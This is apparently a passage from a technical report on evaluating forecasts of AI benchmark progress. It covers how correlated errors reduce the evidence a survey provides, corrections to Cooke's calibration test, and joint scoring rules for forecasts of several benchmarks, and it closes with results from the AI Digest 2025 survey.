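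A single surprise can affect several benchmarks at once. The o3 announcement, for example, raised the records on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath on the same day. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on three of the four measures it examined, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The record on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anyone who extrapolated the slower trend would have forecast too low on many benchmarks for the same reason.

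No published study appears to have measured how strongly forecast errors are correlated across AI benchmarks. Doing so would require many rounds of forecasts, because each round provides only one set of errors.

The misses in the running example don't seem to come from one shared surprise. The results on Cybench and OSWorld were above Narrow's intervals, but the result on SWE-bench Verified was below. Unexpectedly fast general progress could explain the misses on Cybench and OSWorld, but it would have made a low result on SWE-bench Verified less likely. If Cybench and OSWorld always hit or missed together while the other two questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have at most one hit about 7% of the time. That grouping is based on the results, so the 7% is only an illustration.

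### The design effect

Survey statisticians use the design effect to describe how much correlation increases the variance of an average. If every pair among n questions has the same correlation ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

effective number of questions = n / design effect.

With no correlation, four questions count as four. With a correlation of 1, the design effect is 4 and they count as one.

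The calculation must use the correlation between the values being averaged. To test coverage, a scorer averages hits and misses, which are usually less correlated than the forecast errors that produce them. For normal errors with a correlation of 0.5, hits on 80% intervals have a correlation of only 0.16. How much evidence the same four questions provide therefore depends on the kind of mistake being tested.

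| What the scorer tests | Correlation | Design effect | Effective number, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.6 |
| Share of results above the median | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Coverage of 80% intervals | 0.16 | 1.49 | 2.7 |

A shared surprise resembles a forecaster's bias more than it resembles overconfidence, so it does the most damage to a test for bias.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) proves a related result about cutoffs estimated from grouped data, such as the score that 90% of pupils fall below when the pupils come from a few classrooms. The cutoff's precision depends on how often pupils from the same classroom fall on the same side of it, and they can cluster this way even if their scores are uncorrelated. In one constructed example, the scores have a correlation of zero, but falling below the 90% cutoff has a correlation of 0.44. In a test on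 real text, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were as informative as 217 independent sentences for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95% quantile. A dataset's effective size therefore depends on what is being estimated, so a scorer should calculate it separately for each test.

### Why Cooke's test rejects calibrated experts

Calleo extends the design effect to the calibration score in Cooke's Classical Model. The chi-squared test behind that score is valid only if the results are independent.

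Suppose, as an extreme case, that a calibrated expert answers ten questions with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and all ten results always fall in the same bin. They fall in one of the two middle bins 90% of the time, and the test statistic is then 2 × 10 × ln(1/0.45) = 16, which gives a calibration score of about 0.001. Results in an outer bin give an even lower score. The expert always fails, although each stated probability is correct, because the test treats the ten results as independent.

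Weaker correlation has the same effect, but smaller. In large samples with independent results, the statistic behaves like the sum of three squared standard normal variables. Calleo shows that correlation multiplies each squared variable by a weight, which is at least 1 when the correlation is positive. The statistic is then too large on average, so a calibrated expert's score is too often close to zero.

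The design effect is the average of these weights. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective number, which replaces N in the statistic's formula. In the extreme case, the effective number is 1, the statistic falls from 16 to 1.6, and the calibration score rises to 0.66. Cooke's software has a setting called "calibration power" that makes the same adjustment, but there was no statistical basis for choosing its value until Calleo's paper. The right value is 1 divided by the design effect.

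Calibrated experts can make correlated errors however carefully they think about each question. Calleo considers an ideal expert who knows exactly how the quantities vary together, has seen some data, and reports the correct distribution for each quantity. Unless the expert can fully determine the common cause from the data, their errors are correlated. The correlation is weaker for experts with better information, so among calibrated experts, the uncorrected test most heavily penalizes those who know little.

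### The ceiling on the effective number

To calculate the design effect, Calleo assumes that the errors follow a joint normal distribution once each result has been converted to its position in the expert's forecast. For N questions with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × c),

where c is the average correlation that remains after sorting the results into bins. Bins discard detail, so c is smaller than ρ, but for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles it is at least 0.271 × ρ. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/c, which can't exceed 1/(0.271 × ρ), or about 3.7/ρ. If the correlations differ, the ceiling is 3.7 divided by the smallest. With a minimum correlation of 0.25, no number of questions can be worth more than about 15 independent ones.

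The same derivation gives a slightly lower ceiling of 3.5/ρ for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles that Narrow and Wide reported. The next table applies Calleo's full formula to that format.

| Correlation of errors | 4 questions | 12 questions | 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

At a correlation of 0.5, expanding a survey from 12 benchmarks to 50 adds less than one effective question. The true limit in this case is about 4.7, well below the simple ceiling of 7. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about generating extra questions to test language models, since an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic would affect nearly all the questions.

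### Calleo's simulations

Calleo simulated panels of six experts who answered between 10 and 100 questions. Each question had a random position on a square, and errors on nearby questions were more strongly correlated than errors on distant ones. The table gives the results for calibrated experts with the strongest correlation tested. A correct test would reject 5% of these experts.

| Questions | Effective number | Rejected by Cooke's test | Rejected after correction |
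|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 30 | 9.9 | 39.1% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 11.4 | 57.1% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 12.7 | 68.4% | 8.9% |

Asking more correlated questions made Cooke's test worse, because the apparent evidence grew much faster than the real evidence. With independent questions, the test's rejection rate was between 2.9% and 6.1%.

The corrected score in the table comes from simulating correlated results for a calibrated expert many times and counting how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the observed one. When Calleo supplied the true correlations, this method rejected between 3.4% and 6.0% of calibrated experts in every setting. It rejects more in the table because there it estimates the correlations from the same results it tests.

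The correction also makes poorly calibrated forecasters harder to detect, because correlated questions provide fewer independent results. For example, an overconfident expert might give intervals that are 65% of the correct width. Cooke's test detected such experts 65% of the time with 30 independent questions, but only 34% of the time when the questions had moderately strong correlation and the test was corrected using the true correlations. Without the correction, the test detected them 72% of the time, but it also rejected 28% of calibrated experts.

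The correction fails for some kinds of shared surprise. In one simulation, a common factor multiplied the size of every error, as if some years were more volatile than others. Cooke's test rejected between 28.5% and 51.7% of calibrated experts, and the corrected scores still rejected between 14.4% and 20.1%. One unusually volatile year looks the same as a panel whose members are all overconfident. This is a realistic risk for AI forecasts, since a new training method might raise scores on some benchmarks far above expectations and leave others behind.

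### Published panels

Calleo then reanalysed 45 published studies that used the Classical Model, with 453 experts in total and 7 to 21 questions per study. Most of the studies don't report enough about their questions to estimate the correlation, so Calleo recalculated the calibration scores under a range of assumed design effects. If the questions are independent, 75% of the experts score below 0.05. This share falls to 61% with a design effect of 1.5 and to 53% with a design effect of 2, so most of the experts still look poorly calibrated.

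The experts' weights changed less than their scores, because the Classical Model usually gives most of the weight to one or two people and the correction rarely changes who they are. But correcting for a design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the weight in 29% of the studies. Correcting for a design effect of 2 did so in 44% and changed which expert had the most weight in 9%.

In three studies, the questions covered similar quantities in several regions and periods, so Calleo could estimate the correlation between questions. The method describes each question by its type of quantity, region and period, and allows a higher correlation between questions that share more of these attributes.

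| Study | Questions | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 10.9 | 8.2 to 15.2 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13.0 | 10.3 to 14.8 |
| Oil markets and economic growth | 20 | 10.9 | 7.8 to 13.6 |

Assuming independence fit the data poorly in all three studies, but in the oil study only questions about the same region were clearly correlated. Sharing a period or a type of quantity made no detectable difference, which suggests that the method doesn't find correlation in every grouping.

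The correction raised some experts' calibration scores above 0.05 but not others'. All 15 experts in the political violence study had scores below 0.001, and after correction only the best came close, at 0.047. One expert's score in the terrorism study rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but only to 0.017 when Calleo used the type of quantity as the sole attribute. The best expert's score in the oil study rose from 0.011 to 0.107 and stayed above 0.05 under every assumption in the sensitivity check. A scorer who reports a corrected score should therefore show how it changes under other reasonable groupings.

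### Shared bias or shared surprise

If most results exceed an expert's medians, the expert may be biased towards low values, or one unexpected event may have raised all the results. A single set of results can't fully separate these explanations. Calleo therefore estimates the correlation only from how the results are ranked within each expert's forecasts, after removing any overall shift or difference in spread. This prevents experts from receiving a larger correction merely because they are biased.

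The tradeoff is that the method can't detect a surprise that moved every result equally. Calleo also had to limit how far correlation could extend from one question to others, because correlation across the whole set looks exactly like a common bias. In all three studies the estimate reached that limit, so the effective numbers of 11 to 13 partly reflect Calleo's choice of limit. Results from earlier periods could help distinguish correlation from a common bias. For AI benchmarks, that would mean applying the same forecasting method to several past years and checking whether its errors tend to have the same sign within a year.

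The correction also didn't improve combined forecasts. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 questions, weighted the experts by calibration and information, and tested the pooled forecasts on new questions. With the strongest correlation and no cut-off, weights from Cooke's original score reduced the average quantile loss to 0.834 of the loss with equal weights. Weights from the corrected score reduced it slightly less, to 0.858. In a second panel with fewer miscalibrated experts, the figures were 0.808 and 0.829. Cooke's score penalizes every expert too heavily, but it still penalizes the worst experts most, and losing a calibrated expert who knows little hardly affects the pooled forecast. The corrected score is better for judging whether a person is calibrated, but that is no reason to expect it to produce better pooled forecasts.

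Correlated questions also cause a problem for the held-out tests that supporters of performance weights rely on. If an analyst splits correlated questions at random, the same surprise affects both the questions that set the weights and those that test them. An expert who happened to be right about that surprise looks skilled on both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split.

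### Grouping AI questions

Neither Calleo nor Noonan discusses AI forecasts, and the following procedure is a new adaptation of their methods that nobody has yet tested on benchmark surveys. It starts by recording three attributes of each question:

- Skill: what the benchmark mainly tests, such as coding, maths or computer use.
- Date: the period between the forecast and the result. Questions with overlapping periods are exposed to many of the same events.
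- Model release: which model, or family of models, set the final record.

The organiser can fix the skill and date groups before the forecasts come in. The model that sets each record is known only afterwards, so grouping by model release is better as a check on the main analysis. Nobody should choose groups according to which questions a forecaster missed.

The groups then determine the design effect. Suppose a survey has 12 questions in three skill groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups. For a calibration test on 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, the design effect is 1.64, so the effective number of independent questions is 7.3. If the correlation of 0.5 extends across all 12 questions, the effective number is 3.6. A common capability factor probably links the skill groups, so 7.3 is likely too high. A scorer who doesn't know the correlation can publish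 the effective number for several plausible values.

With several years of results, the scorer can estimate the uncertainty directly by resampling groups. The scorer draws whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculates the coverage or average score, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated values shows how uncertain the original value is. Drawing single questions instead would break up the groups and hide the correlation.

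Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions a year for four years, and the 80% intervals contain 8, 8, 6 and 2 of the results. Overall coverage is 60%, and most of the apparent overconfidence comes from the fourth year. If all 40 questions were independent, the standard error would be 7.7 points, and coverage would be 2.6 standard errors below 80%. Noonan's simple formula for groups of equal size uses the variation in the yearly counts and gives a design effect of 3.3, so the 40 questions provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The standard error rises to 14.1 points, and coverage is only 1.4 standard errors below 80%.

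Four groups are still very few, and Noonan warns that both the formula and resampling can be unstable when there are few groups. Drawing four years with replacement gives only 35 different combinations. Narrow and Wide answered questions from a single year, so grouping by date leaves one group, which is too few to resample. The scorer can then only assume a correlation and show how much the conclusion depends on it.

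To compare two forecasters, the scorer should subtract one's score from the other's on each question, then resample groups of these differences. If both forecasters made the same mistake about a new model, much of the mistake's effect cancels out.

### Consequences for sharp forecasts

Correlation weakens the evidence about whether a forecast's width is justified, though it doesn't change the width itself. If the four questions are independent, Narrow's average information gain was about 2.8 standard errors below the claimed gain. If the gains rose and fell together, the standard error would roughly double and the shortfall would be about 1.4 standard errors.

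Under the Classical Model, correcting for correlated errors can shift weight towards the sharper forecaster. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the design effect for the four questions is 1.64. Correcting for it raises Narrow's calibration score from 0.062 to 0.21 and Wide's from 0.42 to 0.63. The information scores stay the same, so on the range from 0 to 100 Narrow's weight rises from 32% to 52%. Narrow's forecasts are no better than before, but the calibration scores now differ by a smaller factor, so the difference in sharpness has more effect on the weights.

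The correction is also too lenient on Narrow, because it reduces the statistic by the same factor whatever the pattern of misses. Narrow missed on both sides, whereas a shared surprise tends to push results in one direction. With so few effective questions, a scorer should treat a higher corrected score as weaker evidence of miscalibration and not as a reason to reward narrow intervals.

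## Scoring forecasts of several benchmarks jointly

Separate ranges for each benchmark don't show how the results will move together. This relationship matters for any claim that combines the results, such as the average score or the chance that every score beats expectations. A joint forecast includes it by giving probabilities to combinations of results.

### Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6

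Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about each of five benchmarks follows a normal curve with a standard deviation s of 10 points, and the forecaster thinks each pair of results has a correlation of 0.6. With n benchmarks and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the design effect raises the variance of the average from s²/n to

s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n.

Here the variance of the average is 0.68s², so its standard deviation is 0.82s. Someone who had only the five separate ranges and assumed independence would calculate 0.45s.

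| Combined claim | Assuming independence | With a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Width of the 80% interval for the average | 11.5 | 21.1 |
| Standard deviation of the gap between two benchmarks | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| Chance that all five results exceed their 90% quantiles | 0.001% | 1% |

The naive interval for the average is too narrow by a factor of 1.84 and would contain the result only 51% of the time. The naive interval for the gap between two benchmarks is too wide, because results that rise and fall together stay closer to each other.

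The correlation is also information in its own right. For normal forecasts, the relative entropy of the joint forecast with respect to a version with the same separate ranges and no correlation is −½ ln det R, where det R is the determinant of the table of correlations. With equal correlations,

det R = (1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 0.4⁴ × 3.4 = 0.087,

which gives 1.22 nats, whatever the value of s. If each forecast is centred near 50, it scores 0.88 nats against a uniform reference from 0 to 100, and the five add up to 4.42. The joint forecast scores 5.64. Adding up the separate information scores therefore misses more than a fifth of what the forecaster claims to know.

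If the correlation between benchmark results really is 0.6, forecasting it raises the log score by 1.22 nats on average compared with forecasting no correlation. If the results are independent, forecasting a correlation of 0.6 lowers the score by 1.43 nats on average.

Assuming that benchmark scores tend to move together makes the joint forecast more informative but the forecast of their average vaguer. The forecaster has ruled out most combinations in which scores rise sharply on some benchmarks and barely change on others, but is less sure whether the whole group will end up high or low.

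### Ways to obtain a joint forecast

An organiser can find the correlation between a forecaster's predictions for two benchmarks by asking a conditional question. Wide's quantiles were 45, 65 and 88 for Cybench and 40, 60 and 80 for OSWorld. Suppose the organiser asks what Wide's median for OSWorld would be if Cybench came out at 88, its 90% quantile, and Wide answers 72. If the joint forecast is normal, the correlation is the shift in the OSWorld median divided by the distance from that median to the OSWorld 90% quantile, or 12/20 = 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 also implies that Wide's interval for OSWorld should shrink from 40 points to 32 once Cybench is known, so the organiser can check the answer by asking for that interval too.

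In a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of rapid acceleration in AI progress, and of its effects on society, given several hypothetical evaluation results. Conditional forecasts like these are hard to score alone because most of the conditions never come true. Combining each one with a forecast of its condition gives a joint forecast, which a scorer can check against any result.

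Correlations are harder to explain to people who aren't statisticians, so a more natural question is how likely one result is to exceed its median if another does. If the joint forecast is normal, the answer is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation, so 50% means no correlation and 70% means a correlation of about 0.6. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five benchmarks to 66 for twelve, and the answers can contradict each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If a forecaster's answer for A and C implies 0.3 instead, the three correlations can't all hold, and the scorer has to decide which answer to change.

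A common-factor model avoids contradictions and requires far fewer answers from the forecaster, who splits the uncertainty about each benchmark into a part shared by all the benchmarks and a part specific to that one. In the five-benchmark example, the shared part has a standard deviation of 7.7 points and the specific part 6.3, so 60% of the variance is shared. Averaging more benchmarks shrinks only the specific part, so the standard deviation of the average would stay above 7.7 points even with a hundred benchmarks.

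*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) provides most of what such a model needs. One of its methods fits an S-shaped curve, y = σ(ax + b), relating a measure of general capability x to the score y on each benchmark, and the paper forecasts scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. To get a joint forecast, an analyst could draw one value of x for next year's best model, put it through every benchmark's curve, add noise specific to each, and repeat this thousands of times. Unlike a single correlation, the curves account for a surprise in capability changing scores less on benchmarks near their floor or ceiling. But a model with one factor cannot represent a development that affects only coding or only mathematics.

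That procedure produces a set of simulated scenarios. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, describe such simulations as the standard way to report a joint forecast, because complicated models rarely have a formula for their joint distribution. People can also write scenarios by hand, such as a stall, a continued trend and a jump, each with a probability and a score for every benchmark. Three scenarios give almost every combination of scores a probability of zero, and the log score would be infinite if one of those combinations occurred, unless the scorer spread each scenario's probability over nearby scores.

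No published survey of AI progress appears to have collected or scored a joint forecast over several benchmarks. METR's pilot and the capability curves come closest. Evidence is also missing on whether people can judge correlations between benchmarks, so an organiser who asks for joint forecasts should test the wording on a small group first.

### Measures of joint spread

There are several ways to measure how concentrated a forecast of several quantities is. The next table applies five of them to the running example, with all values in points except entropy.

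| Measure | Independent | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of the separate forecasts | 10 | 10 |
| Determinant sharpness | 10 | 7.8 |
| Joint entropy (nats) | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| Typical distance between two draws, halved | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Standard deviation of the average | 4.5 | 8.2 |

Determinant sharpness is (det Σ)^(1/2d), where d is the number of quantities and Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists every variance and covariance. It extends the standard deviation to several dimensions, and despite the name, a lower value means a sharper forecast. Its weakness is that it can be low when a forecast is nearly certain about one combination of results but very uncertain about everything else. If the correlation in the example rose to 0.99, determinant sharpness would fall to 1.9 points, even though the forecast would be just as uncertain about each benchmark and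 more uncertain about their average.

Joint entropy is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the joint density. For normal forecasts, it depends only on the determinant of the covariance matrix, so it has the same limitation as the determinant. The two measures differ when the forecast has separate clusters, as entropy and standard deviation do for a single benchmark.

Syrjänen's Gini-type measure S can score a forecast of several quantities with the same formula, using the volume of possible results instead of the length of the range. In one of the paper's examples, the possible results form a cube with sides from 0 to 1, divided into eight equal smaller cubes. A forecast puts 99% of the probability evenly in one smaller cube and spreads the rest over the other seven. S is 0.865, just below the 0.875 it would be if the forecast ruled out those seven completely.

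S gets closer to 1 as benchmarks are added. A forecast spread evenly over half of each benchmark's range scores 0.5 for one benchmark but 0.97 for five. Syrjänen therefore converts the score to an equivalent share of each range, (1 − S)^(1/d), where d is the number of benchmarks. This share is one half in both cases. It does not show how sharpness differs between benchmarks, since a forecast that is very sharp on one benchmark and useless on another can have the same equivalent share as a forecast that is moderately sharp on both.

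In real wind forecasts, S and determinant sharpness agreed closely one day ahead and less well five days ahead. Two of the five-day forecasts had about the same determinant sharpness but S values of 0.81 and 0.94. Syrjänen stresses that S doesn't assess whether a forecast gets the dependence right. No measure in the table assesses this, so a forecaster can look sharper by claiming a stronger correlation.

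The spread of a combined quantity is the most useful number for a reader who cares about that quantity. Organisers who publish determinant sharpness or entropy should also report the spread of the average, because correlation moves that spread in the opposite direction.

### Three joint scores

The log score works as before, with the joint density f at the vector of results y:

log score = −ln f(y).

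The log score of a joint forecast has two parts, one for the forecasts of single benchmarks and one for the predicted dependence between benchmarks. It equals the sum of the separate log scores minus ln c(u), where u lists the PIT values and c is the density of the forecast's copula, the joint distribution of the results after each has been converted to its percentile.

Suppose Narrow and Wide had both used a normal copula with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair of their four benchmarks. Wide's PIT values are fairly close together, so its log score would have risen by 0.55 nats, bringing its total gain over the uniform reference from 2.9 to 3.5. Narrow missed on both sides, which a correlation of 0.6 makes very unlikely, so its log score would have fallen by 2.9 nats, bringing its total gain from −2.2 to −5.1.

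If the forecast is normal, the log score needs only its means μ and covariance matrix Σ. Dropping constants and doubling gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score:

ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

This score remains proper for forecasts of other shapes, but it then depends only on the means, variances and correlations. A scorer who estimates Σ from simulated scenarios needs many more scenarios than benchmarks.

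The energy score extends CRPS to several quantities:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of results. Simulated scenarios are enough to evaluate the formula. If the questions have different units, the one with the largest numbers dominates the distance, so Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen advise standardizing each quantity first and suggest using the mean and standard deviation of past observations. A new survey has no past observations, so its organizers would have to fix the scales in advance.

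Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed the variogram score because the energy score responds weakly to wrong correlations. It compares the gaps between benchmarks with the gaps the forecaster expected:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )², summed over all pairs.

The weights w let the scorer emphasize some pairs, and the order p is usually 0.5. If two benchmarks end at 70 and 61, the observed term is √9 = 3. A forecaster who expected an average of 4 for this pair gets a penalty of 1.

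The table shows the average value of each score for the five-benchmark example if the true correlation is 0.6 and all five forecasts have the same median.

| Score | Correct correlation | Independence assumed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (nats) | 17.39 | 18.61 | 1.22 nats |
| Energy score | 14.4 | 14.7 | 2.3% |
| Variogram score, order 0.5 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 37% |
| Average of the five separate CRPS values | 5.64 | 5.64 | None |

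This example overstates the variogram score's large advantage over the energy score. If two benchmarks have medians 30 points apart, the same mistake about their correlation worsens the variogram score for that pair by only about 1%. The square root function is nearly linear that far from zero, so the expected square root of the gap hardly depends on the gap's spread. AI benchmarks are often that far apart. A scorer can fix this by subtracting a baseline, such as the extrapolated trend, from each result and forecast, as long as the scorer chooses the baseline beforehand and uses the same one for every forecaster.

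The other flaw, which has no such fix, is that adding the same number of points to every forecast leaves all the gaps between them unchanged. A forecaster who is 15 points too low on every benchmark therefore gets the same variogram score as one who is right. An unexpected jump in general capability would produce roughly this error, so the variogram score should never be the only score for AI benchmarks.

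### How well the scores detect wrong correlations

Proper scores favour the correct joint forecast on average, but its advantage may become clear only after a great many results. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is, particularly for the energy score.

Criticism of the energy score began with a 2013 study by Pinson and Tastu, who examined how much the expected score changes when a forecaster gets the correlation between two normal variables wrong. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) reports that the energy score changes by only 7% even in the worst case, where the forecaster mistakes a perfect correlation for none. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a 2025 review, still describes the energy score as relatively insensitive to correlation.

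Ziel and Berk repeated the 2013 study and found the same small percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast used 0.3, the energy score worsened by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. They argue, correctly, that these percentages are the wrong test. Much of any score comes from uncertainty that nobody could have removed, and this part largely cancels when two forecasts are scored on the same results. The right test is the difference between their scores relative to the noise in that difference.

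They measured this with the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. Over 512 rounds with a true correlation of zero, the energy score's statistic reached about 4 for forecasts that claimed a correlation of 0.4 or more. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal data perfectly, reached that level at almost the same error. The variogram score reached it only at a claimed correlation of 0.6, though it did better when the true correlation was high. So the energy score isn't much worse than its rivals, but a survey organiser would still need many rounds. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so reaching 2 in the same setting would take about 128.

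Ziel and Berk also propose scoring the copula separately and multiplying that score by the average CRPS. The copula score isolates errors in dependence, but in their second simulation the combined score built on the energy score was clearly less powerful than the energy score alone. Computing the copula score also requires ranking each benchmark's PIT values across many rounds.

Alexander and colleagues preferred the variogram score. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018, treated each model in turn as the truth, and checked which scores could identify it. The variogram score of order 0.5 did best overall. Their wrong models differed from the truth in several ways at once, so the result provides less evidence about correlation alone than the simulations do.

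Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested each score on 30 outcomes, a smaller and more realistic number. They adjusted the size of each error so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms. These are the detection rates when all correlations are equal and positive, averaged over problems with different numbers of variables.

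| Score | Forecast omits a real correlation | Forecast claims a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 80% | 80% |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 51% | 29% |
| Energy score | 25% | 18% |
| Variogram score | 24% | 11% |
| Average CRPS | 8–9% | 8–9% |

The energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the log score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score's advantage depends partly on the data being normally distributed.

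A more realistic test, based on a network of solar power plants, gave different results. The researchers removed every correlation from the forecasts, an error that would have cut an operator's profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores detected this error every time, while CRPS did no better than chance. When the researchers instead added a small constant to every forecast, CRPS detected the error every time, the energy score 19% of the time and the variogram score 5% of the time. Using CRPS alongside a joint score is therefore safer than relying on either alone.

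A handful of forecasting rounds can be too few to distinguish between sensible models. *WIRED* (2026) compares two models of how four European stock indices move together, one with fixed correlations and one that updates them. Over eight forecast dates, the two models scored almost identically.

### Forecasting a composite instead

A survey can avoid most of this by asking about one number that combines the benchmarks. In *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) treat this as a general way to build proper scores, by combining or transforming the quantities and then scoring the result. Totals, maxima and minima all depend on the correlations between benchmarks, so ordinary single-question scores can test those correlations.

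In the five-benchmark example, assuming independence worsens the CRPS of the average by 7% and its log score by 0.59 nats. The log score of the full joint forecast worsens by 1.22 nats, about twice as much, because it also depends on the gaps between benchmarks, which can't be seen in the average.

Errors on individual benchmarks can also cancel in an average. Narrow's four medians average 62.5 and the results average 69.1, a miss of 6.6 points, although the typical miss on a single benchmark was 10.1. Treating Narrow's forecasts as independent normal curves gives an 80% interval of about 60 to 65 for the average, and a correlation of 0.6 widens it to about 58 to 67. The average result is above both intervals, by 4.0 points with independence and 2.4 with the correlation.

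A question about the average has another use, which is to reveal the correlation a forecaster has in mind. If r is the width of the interval for the average divided by the typical width for one benchmark, and the widths are similar, then

ρ = (n × r² − 1) / (n − 1).

If a forecaster gives 26-point intervals for each of five benchmarks and a 21-point interval for their average, the implied correlation r between benchmarks is about 0.6. If r is above 1, the forecaster's answers contradict each other. The formula assumes normal forecasts, but it requires the forecaster to answer only one extra question instead of ten.

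The Epoch Capabilities Index is the obvious existing composite to use. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. The formula above doesn't apply to the index because it isn't an average in percentage points. In one snapshot of Manifold's market on the highest index score in 2026, traders gave a 28% chance to a score from 170 to 175 and 26% to one from 175 to 180. Spreading the probability evenly within each band gives a median of about 174 and an 80% interval from 165 to 184. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. Readers can't tell from the interval whether the traders expect coding or mathematics to drive the rise.

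### What a small survey can afford

The next table compares the options for a yearly survey. The last column assumes five benchmarks with a true correlation of 0.6. It shows how many rounds it would take for the average loss from wrongly assuming independence to reach two standard errors under the log score.

| Method | Extra answers, 5 benchmarks | Extra answers, 12 benchmarks | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
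| Separate scores only | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| The average as its own question | 1 | 1 | About 33 |
| Joint forecast with one shared correlation | 1 | 1 | About 10 |
| Joint forecast with a correlation for each pair | 10 | 66 | About 10 |

Ten years is optimistic, because it assumes normal forecasts whose medians and widths are all correct. Missing answers are a smaller problem, because a scorer can drop a benchmark from a joint forecast without changing what the forecast implies about the others.

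For a survey of people, the best choice is to collect quantiles for each benchmark separately and add one question about a plain average of the benchmarks. The organisers can score the answers to that question with the interval score and publish each forecaster's implied correlation without ranking anyone on it. Full joint scores suit computer models, which can produce thousands of scenarios with no extra effort and make forecasts for many past dates. If a model's joint density is available, the log score is the most powerful choice. Otherwise the energy score should be the main score, reported with the separate CRPS values and a baseline-adjusted variogram score.

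## What published forecasts of AI progress show about spread

Published records of AI forecasts usually include medians and results, sometimes include coverage, and rarely include interval widths. Without the widths, a reader can't tell whether a group with good coverage was well informed or just gave wide intervals.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey, which supplied the questions for the running example, had 421 respondents. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter, and nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Epoch AI published the median forecasts, the results and the share of valid 80% intervals that contained each result.

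| Question | Median forecast | Result | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 57.7% |
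| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 111 | 73.0% |

The medians come from everyone who answered, but only 35 to 39% of those people gave a valid interval. The 85.8% for OSWorld may still refer to the result that Epoch AI later corrected.

The median respondent was nearly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty baselines probably explain part of the largest error in each direction, on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that a government institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised the stated record to o3's 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues later explained that this score was the best of five attempts, which the resolution rule didn't allow. The record under the rule was about 62% at the time.

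Altogether, 702 of the 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the result. The intervals were forecasts of only seven results, so they were not independent tests. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points and put the rate almost two standard errors below 80%. The seven questions' rates average 76.7%, and the variation between questions gives a standard error of 4.1 points, so the average is less than one standard error below 80%. A surprise shared by several questions would weaken the evidence further.

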